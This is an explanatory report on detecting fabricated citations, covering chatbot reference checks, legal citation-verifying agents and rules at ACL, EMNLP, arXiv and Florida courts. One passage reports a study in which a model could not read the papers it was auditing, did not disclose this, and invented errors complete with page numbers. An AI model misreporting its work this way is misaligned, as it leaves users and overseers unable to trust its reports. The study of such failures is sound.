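The simplest automated check is to ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models about 100 references from their audit, half of which were invalid. On average, the models judged 38% of the references correctly, which is worse than random guessing. They accepted 30% of the genuine references and caught 46% of the invalid ones. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by calling nearly everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 genuine references.

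The models may have found the fakes more convincing than the real references. That could happen if the real ones were obscure papers that CiteVerifier had at first failed to match, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose those references. They enabled web search through an outside service, which they acknowledge may not have given the models their full search tools.

A more structured request can work much better. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) proposes three stages for examiners of student dissertations. The examiner first has a chatbot search several catalogues for every reference and link to each record it finds. For the references that pass, the chatbot compares each field with the record and reports any mismatches. The examiner or the chatbot then reads the cited passages for a sample of references, starting with those that support the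 dissertation's main claims.

Ali and Elawady tested the first two stages on 100 references from student dissertations, including 10 nonexistent works and 10 references with corrupted details that they had planted. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 nonexistent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Claude also caught several of the corrupted references. The study doesn't report how many of the other 80 were wrongly flagged, so it's unclear how much checking the examiner would still have to do. The examiner can at least use the links to confirm what the chatbot reports.

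Without such links, an automated audit can itself contain fabrications. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in academic papers. The errors included misspellings, reversed claims and absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The model found 3 of 6 errors when given one document at a time, 18 of 30 in batches of three and seven documents, and 4 of 144 in six batches of eight.

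The model couldn't read the papers, but it didn't report this and instead listed errors such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and explanations. None of these phrases appeared in the papers. The invented errors had the same absurd style as the planted ones, much as a fabricated reference has the style of its field.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but that is doubtful. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven, and adding one document seems unlikely to make such a difference. The researchers acknowledge that the model, which had to fetch the papers from web addresses, may have failed to open them. They tested one model, once in each condition.

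Their remedy is sound whatever the cause. If a model reports that a phrase appears in a document, a program can search for the phrase and discard the finding if it isn't there. The same search would expose false quotations in a legal brief, such as the 21 in *Noland*, if the program had the text of the cited decisions.

### Agents that look up the law

Legal citations are a good test of automated checking because they have a strict form and their sources are public records. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used chatbots to write them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements by language models of what a case had decided, only 42 of which were correct. Five models then looked for the errors, first without tools and then as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database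 of US court decisions. The agents marked each citation as correct, false or undecided.

GPT-5 did best. It found 82.8% of the errors as an agent and 63.1% without tools. The table gives its results as an agent for each kind of error, from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

| Error | What the checker needs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
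| Nonexistent case | A database lookup | 100% |
| Citation that belongs to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| False account of what the case decided | The text, and someone or something to interpret it | 84.0% |
| Wrong page number | The text with its official page numbers | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free copies of decisions often lack the official ones. Its score on false accounts may overstate its ability, since 258 of the 300 model-written statements were wrong and an agent that marked them all wrong would have scored well.

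Only 47.6% of GPT-5's flags were right, although half of the original passages contained an error. The share would be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. Missing records caused some of the wrong flags. Of the 129 correct citations in the test that CourtListener couldn't find, GPT-5 flagged 24.0% as false, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps in more than a third of the passages, although these were short extracts. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

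The agents also found more than ten errors that lawyers had made themselves. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter for a case in volume 276. These lawyers presumably hadn't used a chatbot, so this kind of check is useful even for briefs written entirely by people.

### Rules that make checking routine

Most of these checks already exist, so their effect depends on whether anyone has to carry them out. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has gone further than most. ACL (2026) reports that reviewers for its 2026 conference found many nonexistent references and that the organisers rejected the submissions containing them. This is good evidence that reviewers sometimes check references, but ACL doesn't give the number, so nobody can work out what share they caught.

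ACL ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, and senior committee members reviewed each flagged reference. They confirmed that more than 100 accepted papers cited works that don't exist. ACL rejected those papers and later required them to go through its normal resubmission process. Checking final versions also catches fakes that authors add after review.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a rule can keep fabricated references out of print. At EMNLP 2025, a conference in the same field, Sakai and colleagues had found more than 100 affected papers after publication. According to GPTZero, EMNLP 2026 planned to check every reference in every submission with the company's tool. Senior committee members would confirm the flags, and a single unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and bar the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Because the rule covers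 unverifiable references as well as fabricated ones, it could also catch an honest reference to a restricted paper.

NeurIPS was less decisive about the accepted papers in which GPTZero found fakes. Statistical Modeling's *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a board statement that the conference was "actively monitoring developments", and takes it as a sign that the board was unsure what to do.

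In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70.2% of researchers strongly supported automatic reference checks in submission systems and 3.2% opposed them. Journals could check references before an editor or reviewer reads a paper, as the political science editor Alison Johnston already does in part.

arXiv relies mainly on penalties. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that careless use of AI could bring a one-year ban, as FlowingData (2026) reports. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". This includes references to nonexistent papers and leftover comments from a model, such as an instruction to fill in real numbers. A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report others. Some banned authors must first publish in a reputable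 journal or conference, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

Such a high threshold protects authors from false alarms, but it also makes the rule easier to apply to crude cases than to convincing ones. A leftover comment immediately proves carelessness. For a convincing fake, moderators have to establish that no such paper exists, and the author may have copied the reference from Google Scholar in good faith.

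The ban is also hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts praised it but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Sigurðsson said detection tools have a short useful life because AI changes and users adapt. Gault (2026) reports that by October, arXiv was limiting submissions, which had doubled in two years, because its moderators couldn't keep up. No figures seem to exist yet on whether the ban has reduced fabricated references.

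Courts have mostly dealt with fabricated citations by punishing lawyers after they file them. Liu and colleagues argue that this hasn't worked, because known cases of such filings have kept increasing despite heavier sanctions. The increase is weak evidence, since courts also notice more fakes than they used to and nobody knows how many there would be without sanctions. Better models may not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

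In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The rule clearly requires the existence and metadata checks, but it is less clear whether "accurately cited" also covers what a case decided. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

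Some people may be unable to comply fully. Most known US cases involve people without a lawyer, who rarely have access to Westlaw or Lexis. CourtListener, a free database, had no record of 2,854 of the 27,949 citations (about one in ten) in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, so someone who relied on it could look up a genuine case and find nothing.

Liu and colleagues recommend free access to all court decisions and suggest that courts consider screening filings automatically. In Canada, where the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction, a tribunal has said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search". But CanLII doesn't allow automated searches, so an open program for checking citations could not use it.
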